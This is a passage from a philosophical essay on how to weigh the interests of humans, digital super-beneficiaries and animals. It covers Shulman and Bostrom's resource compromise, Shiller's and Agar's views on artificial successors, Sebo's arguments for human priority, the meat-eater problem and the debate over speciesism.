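If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, the smallest minds produce the most welfare from a fixed amount of resources. Suppose welfare grows with the square root of resources. A mind that uses a millionth of the resources of a human mind then has a thousandth of the welfare, so a million of them use the same resources as one human and have a thousand times the welfare. If welfare grows faster than resources, the largest minds produce the most. Suppose it grows as resources to the power of 1.5. One mind that uses as many resources as a million humans then has a billion times the welfare of one human, which is a thousand times the total welfare of a million humans. If welfare is exactly proportional to resources, the size of the minds makes no difference.

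Human-sized minds are best only if welfare per unit of resources rises with a mind's size up to about ours and then falls. Shulman and Bostrom think this would require a threshold or a kink in the curve near the human level, which they find a little suspicious.

The best size for a mind could be somewhere in the middle without any kink in the curve. Every mind may need some minimum machinery before it can feel anything, and very large minds may gain less from each addition. Together, these effects would produce a smooth curve with a peak between the extremes. It would be a coincidence, though, if that peak fell at human size. The range of sizes between an insect's brain and a computer with more processing power than all of humanity is enormous, and evolution didn't select human brains for welfare per calorie.

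A human optimum might be less of a coincidence if the best things in life, such as long-term plans and close friendships, are open only to minds above a certain level, and if further growth adds little. The most efficient minds would then be those just above that level. The first species to evolve past it would probably be only slightly past it, and humans may be that species. This is speculative, but no more so than assuming that welfare follows one simple curve from insects to giant computers.

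Even then, a brain the size of a human's need not be designed like one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people. A designer could leave that tissue out or use it for something else, so it seems unlikely that humans are the most efficient possible producers of welfare. How far short they fall is a separate question, and a gap of 20 percent might not even make up for the resources used in switching to other beings.

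### Creating super-beneficiaries and living with them

Total utilitarians count a new happy life as a gain. Shulman and Bostrom write that, for many total utilitarians, failing to fill the future with super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe because it would drastically reduce the future's value. Someone who cares about average welfare has a similar reason to create super-beneficiaries, since each one raises the average.

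Person-affecting views, by contrast, tie the value of an act to how it affects particular people. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On a strict version, nobody has any reason to create super-beneficiaries for the super-beneficiaries' own sake, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people. Oddly, this duty lapses if the only humans who would suffer belong to a later generation that would not otherwise have been born, since they are no worse off than they would have been.

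A strict view of this kind also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it for that reason. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that someone can reject the strict view and still think it neutral to add a happy person to the world. But this position faces an objection that a commenter on *Humans are utility monsters* makes to a view Singer once held. If a decent life and a wonderful life are each exactly as good as no life, the wonderful one can't be better than the decent one. A defender could answer that existence and non-existence are not comparable, so neither life is better than, worse than or equal to no life.

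Many people who see no reason to create happy beings think there are strong reasons not to create miserable ones, even if this requires large sacrifices from existing humans. On some versions of this view, the future as a whole must also contain more good than bad, which could be a reason to create happy super-beneficiaries after all, to offset suffering elsewhere.

Once super-beneficiaries exist, their gains count even on a strict person-affecting view. Shulman and Bostrom say that simple utilitarianism, if everyone complies with it, then implies transferring all resources to them and letting humanity perish if humans are no longer useful. A utilitarian with a strict person-affecting view might therefore have a duty not to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty to give them everything if someone else does create them.

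Most other moral theories are less demanding, and many forbid taking what belongs to someone else. Ordinary political principles could still cause problems for humans. If digital minds multiply quickly and each can claim an equal basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. Giving the money to whoever benefits most could be worse for humans, since the money that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

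*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* notes that states already pay disabled people more because they need more, so fairness doesn't require equal payments. This is right, but it doesn't help if the number of claimants can grow without limit. Shulman and Bostrom offer a more useful comparison. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, societies would surely restrict reproduction, so restricting the copying of digital minds need not be a special privilege for humans.

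### Should humanity step aside?

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. Humanity would end through smaller and smaller generations, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller doesn't propose to force anyone or to encourage suicide. He calls this the "good and decent thing" to do, but not an obligation, and he allows that people might keep a right to have natural children.

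Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, without our diseases and cruelty. He starts from a principle most people accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves a little if this lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice also changes who will be born. Because different people will be born, the choice makes no particular future person worse off, so the wrong must lie in choosing a future with lower well-being over one with higher well-being. Shiller argues that if we have a reason not to choose the worse future, we have a matching reason to choose the better one when we would sacrifice comparatively little.

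One could also accept the first principle because perhaps we owe it to whoever comes next not to leave them badly off. Climate change could violate that duty, but raising another generation of humans with decent lives would not, even if artificial creatures would have had better ones. Shiller also argues that almost every policy does some future harm, so we must count future benefits to permit anything at all. That shows that benefits have some weight, but not that they have enough to justify replacing our species.

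He considers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes life richer. He answers that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already, and that designers could build in whatever imperfections help. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He answers that this would be harder than starting afresh, and that human bodies would still need a great deal of food and land. The third is that diversity would be lost. He answers that artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that a few small human communities could survive for diversity's sake.

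Shiller's principle also applies only if we would lose comparatively little. Many people would find their lives emptier if they expected humanity to end. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that human-like lives which continue after our deaths could make our own lives more meaningful, and that artificial offspring could provide them. If so, humans have a reason of their own to welcome such successors. But this is a reason to create them, and people could do that and still have children.

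### Agar's case against creating posthumans

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks humans may refuse to create beings that would take precedence over them. In his book *Humanity's End*, he defends species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. He thinks radically enhanced people would probably no longer belong to our species, so humans could reasonably judge their lives inferior to human ones.

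*The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post that reconstructs this reasoning, asks why, if posthuman lives lack value only from a human perspective, we shouldn't switch to one from which they have it. Agar replies that species boundaries are more likely to matter morally than cultural ones, but he still has to show what humans would lose by crossing the species boundary. He also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify holding back. Someone who expects posthuman lives to be wonderful can answer that losing them would be terrible too.

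Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, makes a different argument, about "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ours. Shulman and Bostrom note that similar reasoning applies to super-beneficiaries. Agar assumes that post-persons would never wrong us, but they might still experiment on us. Humans think it permissible to perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and post-persons might have an equally good justification for experimenting on humans. Humans would get little of the benefit, just as no monkey gets an expensive Parkinson's treatment before every human patient has had it. People could not complain about justified treatment, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create beings whose needs justify it. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should not create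 them.

Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, objects that what is bad for humans need not be bad overall, because post-persons might gain more than humans lose. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, argues that the comparison with monkeys is unfair because humans often mistreat animals, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. Post-persons might also be morally required to compensate the people they harm.

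Douglas also imagines a world with all the animals we know but no persons. A godlike observer must decide whether to add persons, knowing that many of them will have rich and fulfilling lives but that the animals' lives will get worse. Douglas thinks it is far from clear that adding them would be wrong. If the observer may create persons even though this harms the animals, it is hard to see why we may never create post-persons when doing so would harm us.

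Another reply to Agar seems weaker. *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* argues that humans have a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing only if those people would harm them impermissibly, which morally enhanced people are unlikely to do. But people can have good reason to avoid even a permissible harm. For example, a prospective tenant has a reason not to sign a lease under which the landlord could lawfully evict her.

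Agar (2013), in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, answers Persson that large benefits to the enhanced cannot morally compensate for making victims of the worst off. This argument no longer seems to rest on loyalty to humans, since it would protect whoever was worst off. But it would also protect the animals in Douglas's example, so Agar would have to say that the observer should not have created us. He could avoid this by claiming only that humans have a human-relative reason to oppose the creation of post-persons, just as animals would have had an animal-relative reason to oppose ours. That position is consistent, but it gives an impartial observer no reason to favour humans.

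### The 99.99 percent compromise

Shulman and Bostrom think the two sides may not need to fight over everything. They compare three policies:

- A: 100 percent of resources to humans
- B: 100 percent to super-beneficiaries
- C: 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans

A total utilitarian would rate C about 99.99 percent as good as B, because twice the resources can support roughly twice as many super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be at least 90 percent as good as A from an ordinary human standpoint, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If the economy grew to ten thousand times its present size, 0.01 percent of it would equal the whole of today's economy.

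*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* observes that the 90 percent figure is unexplained. The figure presumably assumes that extra wealth does less and less for people who are already rich, but how quickly the benefit falls off matters. Suppose that each tenfold increase in wealth above today's level adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If there is a trillion times today's wealth per person, A provides twelve such increases and C provides eight, so C is only two thirds as good. Reaching 90 percent would take 10^40 times today's wealth. The figure is much easier to reach if human welfare levels off. If nobody can benefit from more than a thousand times today's average wealth, C gives everyone all they can use once the total is ten million times today's.

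The "ordinary human standpoint" also assumes the number of humans stays roughly fixed. Someone who wants as many happy humans as possible could value C only about 0.01 percent as much as A.

Under those assumptions, compromise C is attractive to anyone who doesn't know which side will prevail. A coin toss between A and B would give each side, on average, only about half of what it wants. The human side should prefer gambling between A and B to accepting C only if its chance of getting A is above 90 percent, and a total utilitarian only if the chance of B is above about 99.99 percent. Shulman and Bostrom add that C hedges against moral error, since either side might be wrong.

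But C scores well because each side measures it against the best that side could get. The scores don't show how the human side's missing 10 percent compares with the other side's missing 0.01 percent. Suppose the human share supports ten billion people, and super-beneficiaries would get a thousand times as much welfare from it. Leaving it to humans then forgoes as much welfare as ten trillion people would enjoy. A total utilitarian who was certain of her theory and faced no opposition would give super-beneficiaries that share as well, though someone who gives less weight to further gains for an already flourishing group might not. An equally confident defender of human priority would give humans the other 99.99 percent.

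The arrangement could therefore break down once one side no longer needed the other's consent. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it. Engineering someone's preferences to secure their agreement may seem objectionable, but they reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that there may be no natural default. They also compare the human share with the expensive protection that societies give to elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. This is a fair case for generosity, but it doesn't show that humans have a stronger claim to resources than digital minds, because societies don't protect white rhinos on the basis of such a claim.

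The compromise also works only when the good at stake can be divided. If a runaway trolley is heading for a fork with one human on one branch and one super-beneficiary on the other, the bystander can save only one of them, so a 0.01 percent share for the human isn't possible.

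## When does an impartial calculation put humans first?

If a pig stands on the other branch instead of a super-beneficiary, an impartial bystander will nearly always save the human, even with the status weight $s$ set to 1 for everyone. It is enough that the human has more to lose or that saving the human does more for others. Both are matters of fact, so the answer can differ from case to case and change over time.

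### One human and one animal

Death takes away the welfare its victim would otherwise have had. Suppose the stranger has forty good years left, the pig has ten, and each fares about equally well within its own welfare range. Rethink Priorities' median estimate puts a pig's range at 0.515 of a human's. The pig loses the equivalent of 5.15 good human years, and the stranger loses nearly eight times as much.

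Humans also have plans. A woman who dies halfway through medical school loses her career, and her years of study come to nothing. A pig may want its next meal, but it probably has no projects that death would interrupt. On a preference theory of welfare, each thwarted plan can count as a further loss. A hedonist counts only the pleasure the plans would have brought, which is already included in the forty good years.

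The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), adds a discount. He thinks the strength of an individual's interest in staying alive depends partly on how closely that individual is connected to its own future, through such things as memory, foresight and intention. A simple version is

$$\text{interest in living} = \text{future welfare} \times \text{psychological connection}$$

where the connection runs from 0 to 1. If the stranger's connection is 0.9 and the pig's is 0.2, the stranger's interest comes to 36 and the pig's to about 1.

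This discount applies to any being with weak ties to its future, including humans, so it differs from a status weight. A newborn with eighty good years ahead and a connection of 0.1 has an interest of 8, less than a quarter of the stranger's. McMahan accepts that death is less bad for a newborn than for an adult, which many people find hard to believe. Total utilitarians have a different reason to reject the discount, because the world loses all ten of the pig's years however weak its connection to them was.

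Plans and psychological connection don't make a human's present pain matter more. If a vet has one dose of painkiller, a pig with a broken leg should get it before a person with a mild headache. Nor does a human always lose more by dying. An old woman with two good years left would lose less future welfare than a young elephant with fifty, even if the elephant's welfare range is a tenth of hers.

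These sums assume that we can compare a year of an animal's life with a year of a human's. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer suggests a way to make sense of the comparison. He imagines turning into a horse, with only a horse's experiences, and then into a human, with only a human's. He then enters a third state in which he remembers exactly what both lives were like and decides which he would rather live again. Singer thinks someone in this state could rank the lives without favoring either species, and would probably prefer the life of the more self-aware being.

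One difficulty is that the judge can't choose without having some tastes. A mind able to compare two whole lives is already more like a human's than a horse's, and may miss conversation more than galloping. Even if the judge were neutral, preferring one human life to one horse life would not show how many horse lives are worth a human one. We could find out by asking the judge to choose between a single human life and several horse lives lived one after another. If the judge began to prefer the horse lives once there were twenty of them, we should divert a trolley heading for twenty-one horses towards one human.

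So these arguments favor one human over one animal, but enough animals can still outweigh a human. Eight pigs together lose more future welfare than the stranger does. With McMahan's discount and the same figures, it takes about thirty-five pigs to outweigh the stranger.

### Knowing how to help

A donor chooses where to send her next hundred dollars, not between all humans and all insects. However much welfare insects have at stake, she has no reason to send the money to them if nobody knows how to help them. Sebo thinks this lack of knowledge is a good reason to limit how much we prioritize insects at present. We know that vaccines help children, but we don't know whether saving a young insect from a spider helps insects overall, since the insect may go on to have hundreds of offspring that mostly die young.

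Sebo distinguishes having no knowledge or power from having very little. The difference matters because large numbers can make up for a small chance of helping, but not for having no idea whether we would help or harm. Suppose a new farming method has a 1 percent chance of giving each of a billion insects the equivalent of one second of good human life, and otherwise does nothing. The expected gain is ten million seconds, or nearly four months of good human life, which could justify a modest sacrifice. But if the method also has a 1 percent chance of harming each insect by the same amount, the expected gain is zero however many insects there are.

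This argument works much better against insects than against hens. Farmers already know how to give a hen more space, and she is likely to benefit from it. Animals are also neglected. Sebo estimates that humans harm and kill tens of billions of domesticated animals and hundreds of billions of wild animals each year. Money may well go further for a neglected group, because people have usually already done the cheapest and most effective things for the groups they have spent the most on.

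If we put humans first because we don't know how to help small animals, we should do so only as long as that ignorance lasts. Sebo expects small animals' claims to grow stronger as we learn more about them and become more able to help them. How soon this happens depends on whether anyone funds the research. A society that never studied insect welfare could keep saying indefinitely that it didn't know how to help. An impartial donor who finds insects hard to help therefore has a reason to fund research on them, and this may be a better use of her money than helping humans or insects directly.

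Some policies help both humans and animals. In an interview on the podcast Examining Ethics (*Jeff Sebo*, 2025), Sebo gives the example of bird-friendly glass, which can save energy as well as prevent collisions. He thinks we may discount distant effects that we can't predict or control well, but should try to reduce foreseeable harms if we can do so in a way people can sustain. He calls the necessary changes in law and politics an intergenerational project, and doubts they will happen within the next decade.

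### Humanity's influence on the long run

Sebo's second reason for helping humans is that humanity's fate will probably determine how many sentient beings can exist in the far future and how well they can live. Earth will probably remain habitable for at least another billion years, and humans might spread life beyond it. If so, a small increase in humanity's chance of surviving could matter more than a large benefit to any population alive today, human or insect.

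This can reverse the verdict on climate change. Sebo points out that even if a hotter planet would have more small animals with good lives, warming might still be bad overall, because it makes humanity less likely to survive and create far more welfare later. Common sense would then be right that climate change is bad, but for a reason few people have in mind.

The argument favors only some ways of helping humans. Preventing a pandemic that could end civilization clearly qualifies, and educating children may. Making a retired person's last years more comfortable probably has almost no effect on the far future, so the comparison with helping hens depends on present welfare alone.

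It also assumes that a future with humans in charge would be better than one without them. If humans built factory farms on other planets, their survival could make the universe worse. Sebo thinks helping animals now is part of how humanity will learn to treat a wider range of beings well. If he is right, a campaign for hens could improve the far future too, so the long-term effects that are supposed to favor helping humans would also give some reason to help hens.

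Sebo expects the best far-future population to consist of either many more beings much smaller than us or far fewer beings much larger than us. In that case, humans would get priority now because they can bring about a future in which other beings have priority. Humans' priority could last for a very long time if only they can look after the future. It would end sooner if other beings could do so equally well, or if nothing humans did could make much further difference.

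### Caring for the carers

People who neglect themselves usually can't help others for long. A nurse who sleeps too little makes mistakes, and a charity that pays too little loses staff. An impartial person can therefore spend money on the nurse's rest for the patients' sake as well as hers.

Sebo applies this to the whole species in his book *The Moral Circle*. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote him as saying that humanity is still early in its education and development, so we have "both a right and a duty" to prioritize ourselves to an extent. He adds that if we can someday sustainably devote most of our resources to nonhumans, we might have a duty to do so, and that humans might eventually have to "live primarily in service of others".

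The comparison with education implies a limit. Parents who pay for medical school expect their daughter to finish her training and treat patients. If carers matter only for the help they give, we should spend money on them only while each extra dollar does more good than it would if we spent it directly on the beings in their care. That may justify providing carers with good schools and hospitals, but probably not second homes.

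The argument also leaves out people who can't care for anyone. Good nursing will not make someone with severe dementia a better steward of the planet. Her comfort counts as much as similar comfort for any other being, but this argument gives her no priority over a pig. A defender could answer that people work harder for others when they know someone will look after them in old age. This seems true, but it would justify her care as an incentive for everyone else.

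In an excerpt from his essay *Against Human Exceptionalism*, reprinted in Humanize (2022), Sebo argues even against the moderate view that humans *contingently* matter more because of their capacities and relationships. He finds this implausible because nonhumans are so numerous and so closely connected to us. His position is consistent with putting humans first, because someone can have priority without mattering more. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he imagines twenty people drowning near a lifeboat that has room for five. The rescuer has to leave fifteen behind, but that doesn't mean they lack moral standing or that she may throw rocks at them.

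Humanize (2025), from a website that defends human exceptionalism, argues that Sebo's demands ironically show how exceptional humans are, because he asks only humans to put others first, just as nobody tries a tiger for murder. The demands do show that humans have unusual responsibilities. But a father has duties to a baby who has none to him, and those duties don't make his pain matter more than the baby's.

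### The meat-eater problem

The indirect effects so far mostly favor helping humans, but another counts against it, because most people eat animals. The philosopher Michael Plant (2022), in *The Meat Eater Problem*, considers Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by must save the child even if it ruins an expensive suit. Singer also argues that factory farming is wrong because of the suffering it causes. Plant worries that someone who accepts both claims may have to give up the duty to rescue, because the person she saves could go on to cause more suffering by eating meat than the rescue prevents.

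He starts with chickens, which account for over 80 percent of the life-years of land animals that people raise for food. According to a 2005 estimate, American farms produced about nine billion chickens a year, which together lived about 1.44 billion years. With roughly 300 million Americans at the time, that is

$$\frac{1{,}440 \text{ million chicken-years}}{300 \text{ million human-years}} \approx 5$$

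chicken-years for every year of human life.

Plant argues that even a single shopper can affect production. If a farm raises chickens in batches of fifty, each purchase might have a one-in-fifty chance of causing another batch, so on average buying one chicken causes one more to live and die. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because when one person buys less, the price falls and other people buy more.

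It is harder to compare a chicken's misery with a person's happiness. Plant thinks it is reasonable to judge that an average hour on a factory farm is about as bad as an average hour of human life is good. He observes that most working hours are only mildly pleasant, while many broiler chickens spend the last part of their lives in chronic pain. If he is right, each year of a meat eater's life contains one unit of happiness and causes five units of misery. On this calculation, a person's life is worth saving only if an average human year is more than five times as good as a chicken-year is bad.

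The result changes greatly with the assumptions. In this table, one unit is the value of an average human year:

| Chicken-years per human year | Misery in each chicken-year | Net value of a human year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −4 |
| 5 | 0.332 | −0.66 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.002 | +0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.332 | +0.83 |

The figures 0.332 and 0.002 are Rethink Priorities' median and 5th percentile for a chicken's welfare range. Using them this way assumes that the chicken is as far below neutral, relative to her range, as the person is above neutral, relative to his. The last two rows are for someone who eats a tenth as much factory-farmed chicken as an American. Plant thinks his conclusion is far less plausible in poorer countries, where people eat much less meat.

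Goods other than happiness could also change the result. If friendship, knowledge, autonomy and health together add four times as much to a person's life as happiness does, even the first row comes out at zero. Plant doubts that they add so much. He asks whether it would be as bad for one person to lose all the value of those other goods as for four people to lose all their happiness. The question may be less revealing than he thinks, since people struggle to imagine losing every friendship and staying just as happy. He also concedes that on some theories the other goods count only once a person is happy enough, and then make up most of the value of a life.

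Substitutes for farmed meat would help the case for saving humans if they arrived soon. In Plant's example, Tim is thirty and has forty years left. If his diet causes five units of misery a year, it cancels his remaining happiness after eight years, so rescuing him does more good than harm only if farming ends before then. Plant puts the limit for a ten-year-old at sixteen years, which implies that the child lives to ninety. If the child lives to seventy, as Tim does, the limit is twelve years.

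Plant leaves out effects on wild animals and on the rest of society, which he admits may be a serious omission, and he doesn't claim to have shown that saving lives is usually bad. More people can mean more scarcity but also more invention. He cites a survey of 65 estimates of how many people Earth can support, in which half the estimates are between five and fourteen billion and a third are above twenty billion. A growing human population also leaves less room for wild animals, whose lives may or may not be worth living.

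Plant rejects the obvious answer, which is to save the child and give a few dollars to an animal charity, because he thinks a utilitarian should treat these as separate acts. If the rescue does more harm than good and the donation does good, the best option is to donate and leave the child in the pond. This follows from his assumptions, but it ignores what would happen if people began to act on such calculations. They would sometimes miscalculate, and would be tempted to do so when a rescue was inconvenient. A society that let children drown because of what they might eat also seems unlikely to start treating chickens better. Sebo argues that treating people as having rights helps to maintain the norms that produce the most welfare over time.

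That is a strong reason to save the child in the pond. It has less force for a donor choosing between two charities, because neither choice breaks a promise or violates anyone's rights.

### Comparing two charities

Suppose one charity saves a child's life for $5,000 and the child gains fifty years of healthy life, so each year costs $100. Another charity moves hens from cages to barns. In Rethink Priorities' hypothetical case, where a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, forty hens together gain the equivalent of one healthy human year for each year they spend in a barn. The two charities do equal good per dollar if the reform costs $2.50 per hen per year. If it costs 25 cents, the hen charity does ten times as much.

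This break-even price depends heavily on the welfare range. At the median of 0.332, the hens' charity does better at any price below $8.30. At the 5th percentile of 0.002, the price has to be below 5 cents. The donor also needs to know how long the reform will last and whether farms would have made the change anyway.

The calculation must also include the animals the child will eat. Suppose each year of the child's life causes half a year of chicken life, a tenth of the American figure, and that these chickens are as badly off as the caged hens. With a range of a tenth, each chicken-year is as bad as 0.05 healthy human years are good, so the child's diet cancels only 2.5 percent of the benefit. An American diet would cancel 25 percent. Under these assumptions, the meat-eater problem makes saving the child somewhat less valuable but nowhere near harmful. The problem looks much smaller here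 than in Plant's calculation because the hen's range is small and the child's years are as good as a human life can be. If the child's life were only a tenth as good, an American diet would make the total negative.

Soil animals can change the result much more. On the mean estimates discussed earlier, for each living person there are enough nematodes to match the welfare capacity of between one and about nine and a half humans. Growing food for one more person might change the number of nematodes by a tenth of that per-person share. If their welfare is halfway between neutral and the worst they can experience, the change is worth between 5 and nearly 50 percent of the child's own welfare each year. That is more than the effect on chickens in a poor country and possibly more than in a rich one.

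But nobody knows whether to add this figure or subtract it. The donor would have to find out whether the new farmland holds more nematodes than the land it replaced, and whether a nematode's life, if it feels anything, is good or bad. If she has no evidence on either point, she can reasonably treat the expected effect as zero and go back to comparing the child with the hens. But even slight confidence that farmland reduces suffering in the soil would count in favor of saving the child, and slight confidence that it increases suffering would count against it, so a little evidence about nematodes could decide her choice.

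### When humans stop being useful

All three of Sebo's practical reasons could disappear. People may learn to help small animals cheaply, other beings may become better stewards of the future, and machines may do the caring. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this makes human priority contingent and temporary. They suggest that in Sebo's later world, a small population of humans might live in protective suits to look after a planet of flourishing microorganisms. They also ask why we should assume that humans may meet their own needs first if other beings' interests vastly outweigh ours. This question is part of their wider charge that Sebo retreats from his principles.

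Farmers fed and sheltered horses because they pulled plows, and most farmers stopped keeping them when tractors did the job better. A person who gets priority because she is useful could likewise lose it when something else becomes more useful.

One reply is that humans would still matter when they were no longer useful. The stranger's forty years give the bystander a reason to save him even if he will never help anyone, and that reason would be just as strong in a world full of capable machines. He would also still come before a single pig. Humans could lose the additional claim that comes from their effects on others. But if there are enough other beings, or they gain enough from the same resources, giving human interests equal weight may still leave humans with nothing, unless they have secured something like the 99.99 percent compromise.

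A defender of impartiality can add that no other kind of being is guaranteed priority either. Elephants come before ants only while an elephant has more at stake than the ants it is weighed against, and a super-beneficiary comes before humans only until something more efficient appears. Sebo observes that a world full of beings like us seems normal to us but would look like a repugnant conclusion to a few much larger beings and like a case of utility monsters to a great many much smaller ones. If every kind of being wanted a guarantee of always coming first, at most one could have it, and an impartial judge could not choose among them on the basis of that wish alone.

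This reply seems right about what impartiality involves. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks that a drowning child should come before any number of chickens, and that this has nothing to do with how much the child will enjoy her life, what she will eat or whom she will help. To guarantee that priority whatever the facts are, they have to give the child's interests more weight than equal consideration allows, or stop adding up interests across individuals.

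## Does extra weight for being human betray impartiality?

The simplest way to give the child's interests more weight is to raise the status weight $s$ for every member of *Homo sapiens* and for nobody else. Suppose $s$ is 10 for humans and 1 for all other beings. A professor, a newborn and a man with advanced dementia each get 10, because $s$ depends only on species.

Such a weight is easy to apply, it covers every human, and it lets us go on adding up welfare. But it may also bring back the favoritism that impartial evaluation was supposed to exclude. The objection runs:

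1. An impartial ranking can give one being's interests more weight than another's like interests only because of a morally relevant difference between them.
2. Being human is not morally relevant in itself.
3. Therefore, a ranking that gives extra weight for being human is not impartial.

Defenders of a species weight can accept the first premise, since they think being human is a relevant difference. The dispute is mostly about the second premise. How much the conclusion would trouble them depends on which kind of impartiality they claim.

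### Three tests of impartiality

Giving extra weight to human interests is neutral between evaluators if Martians should do it too, at the expense of their own interests. A defender could instead hold that each species should favor its own, so that humans multiply human interests by, say, ten and Martians do the same for Martian interests. Philosophers call this indexical speciesism. It resembles the open loyalty to humans that Bernard Williams defended, and anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that everyone should rank outcomes the same way.

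The weight fails the test of equal weight by definition, but anonymity is harder to apply. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, compares Hugh the human with Pete the pig. Suppose a vet has one dose of painkiller, Hugh has three units of pain and Pete has twenty. With a weight of ten, Hugh's pain counts for thirty, so he gets the dose. If the pains are swapped, Hugh has the twenty units and gets the dose again. The rule therefore treats the worse pain only when the human has it, but under an impartial rule, swapping their places shouldn't change which pain the vet relieves.

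A defender can answer that the swap was incomplete, because being human is part of Hugh's position and should have moved with the pain. If Pete becomes a human with three units and Hugh a pig with twenty, the vet treats the human's milder pain both times, and the rule passes the test. But a racist could pass the same way by treating race as part of the position. He would only have to agree that his own pain would count for less if he belonged to the race he despises. We can't decide what belongs to the position without first deciding what is morally relevant, so the swapping test can't settle the second premise.

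It is also unclear whether anyone could trade places in this fuller sense. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, defends human priority, yet she thinks it makes no sense to suppose that one might have been born a monkey. If she is right, two individuals could not exchange species. The test could then swap only their pains, and extra weight for being human fails that version.

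### A Martian, a dog and a woman

In Eando Binder's story *The Teacher from Mars*, which the philosopher James Rachels used against speciesism, pupils on Earth torment a Martian teacher. As Jaquet recounts, Rachels stresses that the teacher has the same intelligence, sensitivity and cares as a human, and differs only in his body. Yet if human welfare counted ten times as much as that of other species, curing a pupil's headache would take priority over curing a migraine nine times as bad in the teacher. Hardly anyone would accept this, just as hardly anyone thinks Superman's pain counts for less because he comes from Krypton.

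Such cases suggest that few people believe in a weight for species alone, whatever they say about humans and animals. *You're Probably Not Really A Speciesist* (2018) goes further and argues that self-described speciesists would give up the general claim that humans matter more once they saw that it conflicts with their deeper beliefs. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, rejects this view because he thinks it makes implausible predictions about how people behave. People may also be inconsistent, giving weight to species when they think about pigs but not when they read about Martians.

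In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan offers a second case, in which genes inserted into a dog make new brain tissue grow month by month until, after several years, she is a person. He was arguing against a different view, that beings that could have been persons count for more, but the case is just as much a problem for a species weight. The dog may learn to talk, make plans and worry about growing old. Under a species weight, her pain still counts for a tenth of her owner's throughout, because she never becomes human. A defender could say that she deserves a higher weight once she is a person, but that would base the weight on personhood rather than species.

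The species weight does much better with a human whose abilities match an animal's. Suppose a woman with severe impairments since birth has roughly the mental life of a chimpanzee. Many people who would allow a painful medical experiment on the chimpanzee would be horrified if researchers performed it on the woman. A species weight directly supports their reaction, and it is hard to find anything else that does. Steinbock doubts that anyone will find a concrete, morally relevant difference between two such individuals.

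Steinbock offers other reasons to protect the woman. Disabled people depend on our care in a way that most animals don't, and we can look at them and think "That could be me". These are good reasons to look after her, but they don't show that her pain is worse than the chimpanzee's. Steinbock admits that her horror at the experiment may not be a moral emotion. Someone who feels the same horror could also respond by sparing the chimpanzee.

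### The alien judge

People's reactions to such cases may be biased, since everyone who has them is human. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore imagine a visitor from space who has our science and our range of ethical views, and must balance the interests of every being on Earth that is or might be sentient. They think it is far from clear that the visitor would put humans first.

The visitor would find plenty that is unusual about humans, including language, law and long-term plans. But these are abilities, and the extra weight under discussion doesn't depend on them. Once the visitor sets them aside, *Homo sapiens* is one species among millions, and it's difficult to see why its interests should be multiplied by ten.

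This is a useful check against self-interest, but it can't refute the species weight. The visitor's verdict depends on which of our ethical views it accepts, and some humans believe that being human matters in itself. If they are right, a good enough judge would agree with them. A visitor with nothing to gain could also be wrong, because it might give extra weight to minds that resemble its own or fail to understand what it is judging. Still, anyone who presents a species weight as impartial has to believe that an outsider with no stake ought to adopt it. Someone who finds this hard to believe probably favors humans out of loyalty.

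### The analogy with racism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, Richard Ryder was campaigning in Oxford in the 1970s when he coined the word "speciesism" for a prejudice he thought similar to racism. Singer made the comparison famous by presenting the cause of animals as the next step after the Black and women's liberation movements. If neither race nor species matters morally in itself, racists and speciesists make the same mistake.

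Steinbock replies that we don't treat animals differently simply because they have fur or feathers. Men who kept women out of schools falsely claimed that women could not benefit from education, but cows really can't. Singer answers that equality doesn't depend on talents, so the racist's basic mistake isn't a factual one.

Steinbock agrees that this holds among humans but asks what human equality rests on. Philosophers such as Williams and Richard Wasserstrom had pointed to capacities that all people share, above all the capacity to suffer. If that capacity is the only basis for equality, then equality must include animals, as Singer says. Steinbock thinks suffering always gives us a reason to act, but that other things also affect how much a being's interests count. Humans can be responsible for what they do, whereas we can't persuade rats that biting our children is unjust and can only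 try to get rid of them. Humans can also help others simply because they recognize a need, and they want to direct their own lives.

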